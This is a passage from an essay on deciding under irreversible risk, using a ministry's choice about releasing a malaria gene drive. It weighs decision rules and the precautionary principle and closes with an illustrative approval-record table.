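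The choice of rule therefore matters more than another round of estimates. The ministry should choose its rule, limits and margins before it sees the planner's scores. Otherwise it can pick a defensible rule that justifies what it already wanted to do. I don't expect one rule to suit every plan, but a sensible default is to use expected value when the people affected can recover from the losses, and to add a cap when they can't.

 

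### When refusing is irreversible too

Refusal often isn't the safe choice worth 0 that we have assumed so far. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, and nobody can undo those deaths. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. He thinks people who worry about irreversibility usually mean either that an action closes off later choices or that it destroys something irreplaceable. Releasing a gene drive closes off later choices and might destroy something irreplaceable, but letting people die is certainly an irreplaceable loss.

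Delay can close off choices as well. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that a drug-resistant form of malaria becomes established, with an irreversible loss of 1,000, and that an immediate release would prevent it. Refusing for five years carries a 9.6% chance of this loss, or about −96 on average. Executing is better even at p = 0.10, where it is worth −10. Waiting a year to learn how the plan would turn out is worth 85 if nothing else can go wrong, but if the chance of resistance in that year is above 4%, the ministry should release now.

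The other rules change too. A cap of 1% now rules out both executing and refusing, so it can't be used to choose between them. Maximin has to include the worst plausible model for refusal. An approver who applies either rule only to the release favors doing nothing.

If the ministry refuses this year, it can normally approve next year, having lost 10, whereas it can never undo a release of the drive. This is the usual argument for favoring refusal, and it is a good reason to put some extra weight on it. But the yearly losses add up, and ten years of them equal the plan's entire gain. The argument also fails when the opportunity is about to disappear, because the ministry couldn't approve the plan later. The ministry should therefore ask the same four questions about refusal as about the release.

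A rival can also make refusal less safe. If a neighbouring country will release a similar drive next year whatever the ministry does, refusing doesn't avoid the 5% risk. But each country may be rushing only because it expects the other to, and both would then gain from agreeing to wait and share their research. Such an agreement works only if each country can check that the other is complying. The claim that a rival is about to act is also a forecast, often from someone who wants the plan approved, and it needs correcting like any other.

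#### The precautionary principle

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes a well-known version of the principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under this version, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. San Francisco's version, which Sunstein quotes, covers damage to people as well as nature. A ministry that adopted San Francisco's version could cite it both for banning the release, to protect the fish, and for going ahead, to protect the children.

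In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposed that regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. For climate change, he argues that it might be best to take precautions now rather than wait, because delay could make the damage irreversible or very expensive to reverse. In the ministry's example, delaying a year is worth at most 50 if the year reveals the outcome. If it reveals nothing, the delay is worth nothing, and the principle gives no reason to pay for it.

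Defenders of precaution object to treating the two sides as equal. During the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, the Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* argued that the choice was between a risk of catastrophic, irreversible harm and no appreciable risk. That objection is fair when precaution would mostly cost an industry profits. It doesn't apply to malaria, where people also die if a plan is refused, but it might apply to a commercial plan with ordinary alternatives.

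Philosophers also disagree about whether the precautionary principle can serve as a decision rule. Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that it is inconsistent with other reasonable requirements for rational choice. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* replies that his formal version of the principle is inadequate and that a coherent rule may still be possible. Even such a rule would need estimates of the harm from acting and from not acting.

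### The approval record

The National Environmental Policy Act already requires US federal agencies to discuss any irreversible commitment of resources that a proposal involves, and courts have insisted that they do so before making the commitment. An approver should write down more than that, as in the invented record below for a ministry that has decided against the self-spreading drive.

| Item | Example entry |
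|---|---|
| Feedback lost | Nobody can recall the drive or repeat the release in this population. Cages show inheritance and survival, but not effects on the region's wildlife. |
| Correction borrowed, and why it transfers | Halved the forecast gain from 200 to 100, using the planner's 60 audited bed-net schedules. The search settings were the same. Errors may be larger for releases, so we doubled the range. |
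| Independent checks | A second model, built from separate surveys, put the gain at 70 on the first submission. Both models leave out adaptation by the parasite. |
| Steps still reversible | Cage trials and releases of strains that die out. Nothing after the first open release of the drive. |
| Cost of refusing | About 10 a year, plus a possible 2% yearly risk of drug resistance. Review in 12 months. |
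| Rule applied | Expected value, with a 1% cap on regional disaster, which we fixed before seeing the scores. We estimate the risk at 5–10%. Refused, and approved a strain that dies out instead. |
| Evidence that would have changed the decision | Proof in the wild that a second drive can remove the first, or a yearly risk of drug resistance above 5%. |

The last entry is the hardest to fill in honestly. If the approver can't name a finding that would have changed the decision, the checks did not influence it. Naming one also gives researchers something to look for before the next review.

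The ministry should archive the record whatever it decides. If it refuses the release, it will not observe the release's effects, but it can still test its forecast of what would happen without it. After 12 months, the ministry can compare actual malaria cases and the spread of drug resistance with the figures it used, and correct those figures before it considers the drive again.
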